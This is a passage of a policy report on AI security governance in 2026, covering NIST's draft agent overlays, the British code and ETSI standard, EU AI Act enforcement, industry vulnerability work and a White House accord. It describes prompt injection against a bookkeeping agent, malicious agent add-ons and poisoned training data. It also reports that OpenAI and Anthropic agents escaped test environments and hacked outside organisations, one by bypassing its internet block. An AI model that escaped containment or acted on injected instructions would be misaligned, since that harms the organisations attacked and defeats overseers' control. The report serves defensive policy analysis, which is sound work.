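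The outline compares the check for commands to the way defenders spot SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a box meant for, say, a surname. The comparison is misleading for a language model. A database command has a strict grammar, so software can reliably distinguish it from a surname. But an e-mail that says "we have changed banks, please use the details below" may be a genuine notice from a supplier or an attack, and no filter can distinguish the two from the words alone. Two of the groups that responded to CAISI cited research in which attackers who adapted to a defence got past it more than 90% of the time.

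Logging (AU-02) is also only a proposed addition to the overlay, but the outline includes automatic monitoring (SI-04(02)). The firm would record which e-mails the agent read, which tools it used and what it paid, and software would alert somebody to unusual activity. These measures could catch an attacker who takes many small amounts, each below the limit. They would probably not prevent the first payment, and an alert sent on Friday night is of little use if nobody reads it until Monday. The agent also needs the separate identity that AC-06 recommends, because if it logs in as the bookkeeper, the log may not show which of them made a payment.

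Add-ons can expose an agent to a different attack. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment to CAISI from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites a security firm's study of ClawHub, a marketplace for agent add-ons called "skills". The study found that 824 of about 10,700 skills were malicious, or roughly one in thirteen. A malicious skill can use whatever permissions the agent has. Least privilege limits the damage, but a firm using agents also has to check where its software comes from. NIST lists this check among the possible additions.

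The cheapest way to close the largest gap is an old anti-fraud rule that requires a person to telephone the supplier before anyone changes its bank details. The rule works because it does not depend on the agent's judgement.

### What companies and outside groups asked for

CAISI's request covered three kinds of risk: attacks through the data an agent reads or learns from, models with hidden backdoors, and models that pursue the wrong goal even though nobody has tampered with them. It excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to attack others.

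Wallsten and Oh Lam counted more than 80 substantive comments. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic replied, as did banks, defence contractors, security companies, universities and California's privacy regulator. The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing documents to agents rather than start a new system. Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group that sells no products, all asked for this.

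Many companies also agreed that a model's refusals are not enough protection against prompt injection. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wanted at least one fixed check outside the model, like the bank's payment limit in the example. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, recommended running agents in separate virtual machines. Containers, the more common alternative, share the core of one operating system, so an agent that breaks into the core may reach everything else running on it.

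Some proposals would benefit the companies that made them. Okta, which sells identity management, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". That may well be good advice, for reasons seen in the building firm's log. But Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever identity design NIST chooses will become the default, which would give its owner a lasting advantage. They are less worried that any one company will control the whole framework, because the comments came from many parts of the industry. Trade associations wanted the guidance to stay voluntary. One, representing app developers, warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of a giant cloud company.

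Outside groups were more willing to ask for obligations. FDD wants agencies to buy only from companies that meet updated NIST standards and provide an "AI bill of materials", a list of what went into a system, including where its data came from. It also asked NIST to give priority to the agent overlays and publish interim advice for agencies that cannot wait. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), proposed a technical design for supervising agents while they run. It also proposed a standard way to decide who gets access to models with advanced cyber abilities, a problem that CAISI's request had mostly left out.

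### What NIST has adopted

In May, CAISI published its own account of the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It found wide agreement that agents bring new threats, that security worries are holding back their use, and that the usual cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help people share information and promote standards.

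NIST is building on what already exists, as commenters most often requested, but it had chosen that approach before anyone replied. Its concept paper for the overlays dates from August 2025, so the comments seem to have supported the plan more than they shaped it.

Later documents match some of the requests. Anthropic and Microsoft had pointed out that existing definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that has permission to use a system and then does harm. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defined a "control incident", which can occur without an intruder. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), published the same month, continued NIST's blog series on how agents identify themselves and get permissions. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy with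 a new index of attacks on agents. NIST may have planned some of this anyway, and none of it replaces the missing overlay. The overlay's project page does not offer the kind of interim advice FDD requested.

### Do ordinary controls suit unpredictable systems?

FDD's main criticism is that NIST designed its frameworks for deterministic software, which does exactly what its programmers wrote. FDD finds gaps in the catalogue's controls on access, identity, logging and suppliers. It adds that NIST's guide to secure development for generative AI covers building a model but not running an agent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, says an organisation now has to trust a system's judgement as well as its ability to carry out instructions.

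The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit group that campaigns on the risks of AI, argues that the threats differ in kind, since an agent can change its behaviour after reading malicious text while its code stays the same. This is a problem for the many organisations that protect software by recording its approved state and investigating any change. If an e-mail makes the building firm's agent act against the firm, every file still matches the approved version, so the check finds nothing wrong.

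But unpredictability is also a good reason to use some of the old controls. A payment limit works whether or not anyone can predict the agent. FDD itself writes that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which somebody let the agent do something it should never have been able to do. FDD recommends an engineering method from Idaho National Laboratory that starts with the outcomes an organisation cannot accept and removes the ways to reach them. The building firm might begin by making sure no single account can empty its bank balance. This method works less well for harms nobody thought of, so FDD would combine it with monitoring and human oversight.

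The older approach is weakest at measuring how often an agent goes wrong. An auditor can confirm that a payment limit exists, but an agent may stay within it and still pay the wrong bill. Researchers at Princeton told CAISI that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. Even at 99.9%, an agent that makes 1,000 payments a month would get about one wrong. The catalogue needs tests that are run many times to measure an error rate, and run again whenever the supplier changes the model. FDD asks for something similar, with new tests after every significant update.

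In the overlays, NIST also assumes that an organisation already has a working security programme and has put in place the "moderate" set of NIST controls, which is for systems where a breach would do serious harm. That is reasonable for a federal agency, but a dental practice that buys a booking agent probably has neither. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption.

### Does drafting keep pace?

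NIST first hoped to publish a full draft of one overlay early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target to between April and June 2026. It updated the project page on 20 October to announce the switch to "Super Intelligence" in the overlays' name, but the January outline was still the newest text.

Under the January schedule, NIST would finish the whole series in 2027, at least 16 months after the concept paper. At the pace the British institute estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone would double more than three times while NIST wrote the overlays. The Cyber AI Profile has also moved slowly. NIST planned the next draft for 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May, but late in the year its *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments".

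The delay matters less for some controls than for others. Advice to give an agent few permissions will still be sound in 2028, but advice on filtering prompts may be out of date by the time NIST publishes it. NIST could reasonably release the lasting advice first. It chose instead to start with predictive AI and cover agents last, although FDD noted in March that federal agencies were already using agents. Predictive systems are simpler, so starting with them may be a good way to work out the method, but the users with the newest problems will wait longest.

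Money may explain part of the delay. NIST's schedule for the overlays depends on "available resources". For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, and directed up to $10 million to expanding that work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. CAISI also has to test new models and cannot postpone those tests. The administration has proposed cutting NIST's budget for fiscal 2027, MeriTalk reports. Congress gave NIST far more than the administration wanted in 2026 and may do so again, but while its budget is uncertain, NIST will find it hard to hire specialists whom AI companies also want.

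### Who follows the documents

There is little evidence on how many organisations follow NIST's advice on AI. In January, CAISI asked how far developers and users of agents had adopted the relevant guidelines and what stopped them, which suggests that it lacked good figures of its own. The comments repeatedly cite NIST's catalogue, its Cybersecurity Framework and its AI Risk Management Framework, which shows that large companies know the documents and would like NIST to extend them. But citing the documents doesn't establish that a company's products meet them, and companies that write to NIST are probably more careful than others.

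Adoption is also hard to define, because NIST lets organisations use as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as they like. A company that applies one control and a company that applies fifty can both say they use the AI overlays. Such claims will be hard to trust without checks like those assessors make under the Pentagon's certification scheme.

NIST is trying to make its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) easier to use. *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (Vance, 2026) describes an August draft with ready-made prompts that people can give a generative model to help them review their policies and compare their current security with their goals. The draft includes an invented company's files to practise on. Using the prompts could save a small firm days of paperwork, but the model could also produce a convincing description of safeguards the firm does not have, so somebody still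 needs to check the result against the real systems.

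## How a British code became a European standard, and what EU law requires

While NIST was still drafting its overlays, Britain finished a shorter text on AI security and Europe adopted it. The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025, and by the end of that year the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) had turned it into a European standard with almost the same wording. Both texts are voluntary. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes binding security duties, but lawmakers have postponed them, partly because the technical standard on how developers of high-risk systems should meet them is late.

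### The thirteen principles

The code builds on guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023. The government consulted on the plan in the summer of 2024 and reports that 80% of respondents endorsed it. The code's principles cover the whole life of an AI system:

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Teach staff about threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
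| Development | 5. Track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test |
| Deployment | 10. Inform and support users |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide security updates; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Duties depend on an organisation's role. A developer creates or adapts a model, a system operator deploys it, and a data custodian controls who may use the data. One company can have all three roles. The code is not meant for academics who build systems only for research.

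The principles are divided into 72 provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement for anyone who chooses to follow the code, and "should" marks a recommendation. By a simple count, 49 provisions contain a requirement and the other 23 contain only recommendations. The recommendations include repeating security tests after a major update and hiring independent security testers, so a company could meet every requirement without having an outsider test its product.

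### From code to standard

When the UK government (2025) published the code, it explained that it had planned from the start to submit the text to ETSI. Members of ETSI's committee on securing AI worked on the text, and ETSI issued it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. Companies, universities and government departments join ETSI directly. Its committees try to reach consensus, but if they have to vote, members that pay higher fees have more votes.

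A European standard needs wider approval. ETSI consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries on the draft between 8 September and 8 December 2025, and SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports that they approved it in a vote. ETSI published the standard, EN 304 223, as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

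The European standard keeps the British text almost unchanged, although ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the standard as a broad collaboration between governments, industry, academics and other standards bodies. It has the same 72 provisions in the same order, and most of the changes are outside them. ETSI added a guide to how the roles relate to the AI Act, under which a developer can be a "provider" and a system operator a "deployer". It removed a table that helped companies work out whether the code applied to them, along with references to British data-protection guidance. It also dropped documents by Microsoft and Deloitte from the list of sources.

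The text may have changed so little because the government had already consulted widely on it. Writing the first draft also helps, since anyone who wants something different has to argue for a change. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the British technology trade association techUK, reports that the government will update its code to match the standard.

### Meeting two of the principles

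Suppose a company adapts an open-weight language model into a chatbot that gives hospital patients health advice and books their appointments. The company is the developer and the hospital is the system operator.

Principle 8 requires the company to keep records. If it trained the chatbot on public medical web pages, it must document where and how it got them and how it used them. The standard recommends recording each page's address and the date and time of the download, because people usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. If somebody learns that a vandal changed the dosage on one page for a week in March, the company can check whether it copied the page that week.

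The company must also publish a cryptographic hash of the model files it supplies. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. The hospital can calculate the hash of its own copy and compare it with the published one.

An assessor could pick 50 training pages at random, ask for the record of each, and check the hash of the file on the hospital's server. These checks are quick and give clear answers, but a matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since the company published the hash, and the file could already have had a backdoor by then. The company may also know little about the data used to train the open-weight model it started from. The standard lets an operator use a poorly documented model if it justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risk and adds other protections.

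Principle 9 requires the company to test the chatbot's security before releasing it. The hospital must then test it again, with the company's help, before patients use it. An assessor would ask for the test plan and results, and for proof that the tests covered the version the hospital runs. The assessor might also send the chatbot a document with a hidden instruction to reveal another patient's appointments.

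Deciding whether the chatbot has passed is much harder, because the standard doesn't list attacks to try or set a maximum success rate for them. A company that tried only known attacks could truthfully record that it had tested its product, even though new attacks worked far better in CAISI's hijacking tests. ETSI's companion document on assessment, TS 104 216, might make such judgements more consistent, but according to techUK it was still in development in January 2026.

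### Security duties in the AI Act

The AI Act applies to companies that offer AI in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders who try to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model, but the article sets no test scores that systems must reach.

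Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It must also adequately protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Frontier laboratories therefore have a legal duty to protect their weights in the EU, but not in the United States.

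The EU changed the dates in July 2026, when it amended the act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The leasing trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the deadline for older general-purpose models.

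| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | General deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including Article 15 |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI built into products |

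The maker of the hiring software therefore has 16 more months to prepare. According to the amending law, compliance was more of a burden than expected because standards were late and national governments were slow to set up their own supervision.

### The missing harmonised standard

Developers can meet Article 15 in any way that works, but harmonised standards make compliance easier to show. The European Commission asks a standards body to write a standard that supports a particular law and, if it accepts the result, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who follows the cited standard then has a "presumption of conformity": authorities must assume the product meets the parts of the law that the standard covers unless they have evidence against it. A developer without such a standard has to persuade the authorities that its own approach is good enough.

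EN 304 223 is a European standard but does not appear to be a harmonised one. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for it. ETSI promotes the standard as supporting the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions. Following it should give a developer useful evidence of compliance, but not the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard can provide.

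A joint committee of two other standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standard meant to provide that presumption. Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including Britain. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), is more demanding than the ETSI text. It sets out how to prevent, detect and respond to each of the attacks in Article 15, repair the damage and limit the effects. It also has a chapter on testing, with a section on acceptance criteria.

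If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets a developer use something else and justify it in the technical documentation. That makes sense in a field where methods change quickly, but two developers could follow the same standard and end up with very different protection. The section on threats to generative models is only about one page of a twelve-page chapter on measures. Developers of systems based on language models will probably need more help, especially with prompt injection. The draft leaves out ordinary computer security, which developers have to cover with other standards.

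National bodies collected comments on the draft from mid-May to mid-July 2026. CEN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a Lithuanian catalogue entry, lists a formal vote as still to come. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, CEN and CENELEC have agreed to skip that vote for some drafts that do well at the comment stage, to deliver the AI Act standards by the end of 2026.

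That looks optimistic. A related standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, went out for comment in October 2025 and is listed for publication on 31 January 2027, 15 months later. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would appear in August 2027, less than four months before the first high-risk systems have to comply. The Commission would also need time to check and cite it.

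The Commission had asked for the AI Act standards by April 2025. They are late partly because the committee has to turn broad legal duties into testable requirements while the technical methods are still changing. It also relies on unfinished international work. For example, the draft takes its definition of data poisoning from an ISO text that was itself a draft. Each round of comments takes time to resolve as well. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a new calendar with strict time limits but dates that were subject to regular updates.

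Postponing the duties means small developers don't have to guess what Article 15 requires. It also leaves people exposed to insecure systems for longer, and it could reward slow drafting by companies that would prefer no rules. The new dates are fixed, so another delay to the standard would not automatically postpone the duties, though lawmakers could amend the act again.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

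Article 55 has no harmonised standard yet either. For now, developers can show that they comply by using the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is separate from the British code. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign still has to obey the law and show its compliance in another way.

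The safety and security chapter requires each company to set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, roughly the groups RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. For unreleased models, a company should keep a register of every copy of the weights, encrypt the weights and limit who can access them. The insider threats it must guard against include a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems.

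These security commitments do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. But a model could be less capable overall than an open-weight model and still be better at something dangerous, such as writing exploits.

### The Commission's powers and its first inquiries

Before August 2026 the Commission could only ask companies to cooperate. It tried for months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and Anthropic agreed in June, according to The Next Web. Since 2 August the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the office can also fine a company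 just for refusing to provide information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the public regulation, in force since 10 August, that sets out how companies must give access to a model and how the Commission chooses outside experts. A company facing a fine can see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings. Anthropic had no comparable procedure available to it in June, when the US Commerce Department restricted its models within hours.

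The AI Office may have too few people to use these powers often. The Next Web counted 36 staff in the unit responsible. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives an official figure of more than 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The staff can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

The first reported use of the powers came within weeks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported on 9 September that the Commission had sent selected developers questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the developers. She said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some.

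In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations during tests that summer. Constantin (2026) explained in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and made formal requests. Among other questions, the Commission asked leading developers whether they run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

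Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escapes might still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. That argument is probably stronger for a model that a company already sells than for an experimental one, because the seller has a continuing duty to manage the model's risks. If the exemption covers all testing, the Commission would have little power over the stage at which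 these agents did their damage. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that developers must address, but does not explain how far that duty extends into testing.

US pressure may also limit enforcement. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could bring a similar threat.

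### Do large companies control the standards?

Critics of the standards system argue that large companies dominate the committees and write rules that suit themselves. A multinational can pay engineers to attend years of meetings and take part in several national bodies through its subsidiaries, which a patients' group or a ten-person start-up usually cannot do. This matters more when a standard is harmonised, because private committees then help decide what the law requires in practice.

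Little data is published on who sits in these committees, but the sources cited in EN 304 223 give some indication of who influenced it. Its reference list has 20 entries besides ETSI's own documents, the AI Act and two international standards. Public bodies produced 11, including three from NIST. Companies including Google, Amazon, Cisco, Nvidia and OpenAI wrote or co-wrote six, and the other three came from non-profit or research groups. British officials had settled nearly all of the wording before ETSI's members worked on it. For this standard, there is better evidence of government influence than of corporate control.

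Some of the wording suits businesses. Operators choose their protections based partly on cost and their "corporate risk tolerance", so a hospital could decide that a rare leak of patient data is acceptable. But ETSI's corporate members did not add the phrase "corporate risk tolerance", which was already in the British code.

Less is known about who shaped the CEN-CENELEC draft. CEN-CENELEC's members are national bodies, so no company has a vote, and ETUC notes that anyone in a member country can comment on a draft. However, reading the draft can be expensive. DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the German catalogue entry, lists it from €149.80, whereas ETSI's standard is free to download. The Lithuanian catalogue entry shows no comments. Comments come after the working group has made most of the important choices.

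Defenders of the system reply, with some truth, that only the large companies know how to secure large models. Someone who has trained a model on billions of web pages can tell a committee whether recording each page's address is practical, and a committee without such people might write requirements that nobody can meet. But universities, security firms and government testers also have relevant expertise, as the British institute's work on new hijacking attacks shows. Technical knowledge also does not settle how much risk patients should accept from a hospital chatbot, which patients and doctors are at least as well placed to judge.

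The EU has tried to limit companies' influence on standards without losing their expertise. Under a 2022 law, only national standards bodies can make decisions on standards that the Commission requests, including ETSI's. An advisory forum under the AI Act, with 174 members from industry, academia and civil society, also advises on standards, Agence Europe reports. Neither measure pays for a small organisation to spend two years in a working group. Free drafts, published lists of each group's members and their employers, and money for smaller participants would make it easier to see who is shaping the rules and to challenge them.

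## Industry bodies, shared vulnerability work and signed commitments

AI companies also work on security outside the standards committees. They share lists of known attacks, fix software they all use and sign public commitments. Almost all of this is voluntary, so it tends to work best when companies benefit from it, as they all do when somebody fixes a flaw in shared software. Commitments are harder to keep when they might delay a product launch.

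### Industry groups and their lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation known for its top-ten list of flaws in web applications. Its money comes from members, sponsors and conferences, and volunteers write the lists. In 2023 it published a similar list for applications built on language models, which it revised for 2025. Prompt injection comes first in both editions. Another entry, "excessive agency", covers agents with more permissions than they need, such as a bookkeeping agent that can change suppliers' bank details. OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025. A small firm can read these lists in an afternoon. Contributors rank the risks largely by judgement, so the order does not show how often each attack happens.

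MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, keeps a much longer catalogue called ATLAS. It copies the layout of MITRE's catalogue of ordinary hacking methods, which many security teams already use. ATLAS sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to achieve at each step, such as finding out which model a company uses, getting access to it or stealing its data. A bank, for example, can go through the steps and mark the ones its monitoring would detect. ATLAS also includes real cases, such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse within a day of its launch in 2016. American, Australian and other allied cyber agencies pointed readers to both ATLAS and OWASP in joint guidance in 2024.

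The Frontier Model Forum resembles a trade association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, Amazon and Meta joined the next year, and members' fees fund it. The forum publishes papers on testing models and safeguards, and it responds to governments' requests for comments, including CAISI's request on agents. In March 2025 its members agreed to warn one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. They share these warnings privately, so outsiders cannot easily judge how useful the warnings are.

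The Coalition for Secure AI, launched in July 2024, has a broader range of corporate sponsors, from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia to the payments company PayPal. Their engineers write free guidance on subjects such as checking where a model came from and responding to an attack on an AI system. OASIS Open, an established standards consortium, hosts the coalition, which may make it easier to turn the guidance into formal standards.

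Funding probably affects what each group can publish. MITRE can add a case that embarrasses Microsoft, as it did with Tay, but a forum funded by fees from a few frontier developers would find it much harder to publish a ranking of how well each of them protects its model weights.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected defenders early access to its Mythos models. It began in April 2026 with about a dozen large partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and by June the total was over 100. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

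The 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD's networking code shows how a flaw gets from a model's report to a repaired computer. To find it, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic put source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model to rate each file from one to five by how likely it was to contain a serious bug. Separate copies of the model then worked through the files, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy read the code, guessed at a flaw, ran the program to test the guess and wrote a report with steps to reproduce the problem. Another copy checked that the bug was real and worth reporting. For serious bugs, hired experts checked the report again before Anthropic sent it to the software's maintainers.

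OpenBSD's developers then had to write a fix, check that it did not break ordinary connections, and publish it. They had done so by the time Anthropic described the bug in April, but everyone who runs OpenBSD still had to install the patch. Delay is risky because once a patch is public, an attacker can compare the old code with the new, see what changed and attack machines that have not been updated. Models make that comparison faster, which is a good reason for CISA's three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws in federal systems.

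Anthropic could not yet describe most of the other flaws, so it published cryptographic hashes of its reports on some of them. When it releases one of those reports, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that the report existed when the hash was published.

When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found, partly because many of the reports were new. Mozilla, which has paid security staff, moved quickly. It wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that Firefox 150, released two weeks after the announcement, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The two figures may be based on different definitions of a flaw, but Mozilla's shows that a well-staffed team can deal with hundreds of reports, which a volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings cannot do. Glasswing's budget does not match that problem very well,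 because Anthropic offered 25 times as much in computing as in cash. Free use of the model could help people write patches as well as find flaws, but somebody still has to review each patch.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, is more open than Glasswing. Security workers who prove their identity can use OpenAI's models with fewer refusals. In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to accept more security requests, and planned to extend the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. A hospital's only security engineer would be unlikely to get into Glasswing but has a reasonable chance of getting into this programme. However, thousands of people are harder to vet than 50 organisations, and a criminal who passes the check once with a stolen identity can then use the models.

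### What a clearinghouse could add

Separate programmes can interfere with each other. If ten companies use models to scan the same video software, its maintainers may receive ten reports of one bug. Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to work with the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse for this problem. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* quotes the order as calling for a body that "coordinates and deconflicts scanning", in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators.

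The clearinghouse could divide up the software to scan, combine duplicate reports and tell maintainers which flaws to fix first, such as putting a flaw in a power station's control system ahead of one in a game. However, it cannot make a volunteer write a patch, and a company that joins voluntarily can still choose not to report flaws its model found.

It would probably also need an older shared service called CVE, which numbers each publicly known flaw so people can tell whether they are discussing the same one. CISA funds MITRE to run CVE, and in April 2025 the contract came within a day of expiring. A year later, CISA said that AI companies would play a bigger role in the programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

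A good clearinghouse would also be a tempting target because it would hold a list of unfixed security flaws. Foreign spies would want that list, and so might the part of the NSA that breaks into foreign systems. The NSA's reported wish for a first look at code-breaking research raised the same conflict. Companies would have more reason to share what they find if a published rule allowed the clearinghouse's members to use reports only to fix the flaws.

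### The accord of 29 September 2026

The most prominent voluntary agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with the leaders of six companies after a lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026. Five were chief executives: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and xAI's Elon Musk. The sixth was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were also at the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies train their own models and rent out the computers on which many other companies run theirs.

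The accord itself takes up one page and has a second page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats.
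2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer also responds to that summer's escapes from test environments. Companies promise to stop their models from breaking into computers or using them "in unintended ways" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). But *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that leading laboratories already had controls against this. In August OpenAI disclosed that a model had bypassed the mechanism meant to keep it off the internet before breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts models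 for other developers. The useful part of the accord is therefore the checking in the other three layers.

The second layer depends on whether executives listen to the internal team. On the day of the lunch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face breach. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* adds that executives had pushed for faster testing, according to company e-mails seen by the newspaper. The accord does not give the internal team the power to stop a launch, and without that power a team can do its job well and still be overruled.

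External auditors could help, but each company finds its own, and the accord does not specify what they should test or what counts as a pass. Deutscher mentions an existing private standard, a framework for AI audits from the start-up AIUC, which consulted several AI companies and more than 250 executives at large American firms. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work on standards, but until they choose one, two auditors could examine similar controls and reach different conclusions. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the results.

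The board committee has a similar weakness at companies controlled by their founders. Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace a director who presses him too hard. The committee would still have some value there, because its members would find it harder to claim afterwards that nobody had warned them.

### What happens if a company breaks its promise

Stan reports that the accord has no penalties or deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). He also said he might set up a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The Super Intelligence Force has a working group on the accord, but it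 cannot fine anyone.

Companies sometimes police each other. Amazon's report of a jailbreak led to the removal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, but only after the Commerce Department intervened. Without such an authority, a company that learns a rival has broken a promise can do little except complain, privately or publicly, and it may not want to if it has problems of its own.

Existing law might cover some breaches of the accord. The Federal Trade Commission could sue a laboratory for falsely advertising a successful external audit, though Duball notes that Trump left it out when he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch people who misuse AI. A laboratory that never hired an auditor, and never claimed to have done so, would be harder to pursue because the accord set no deadline for hiring one.

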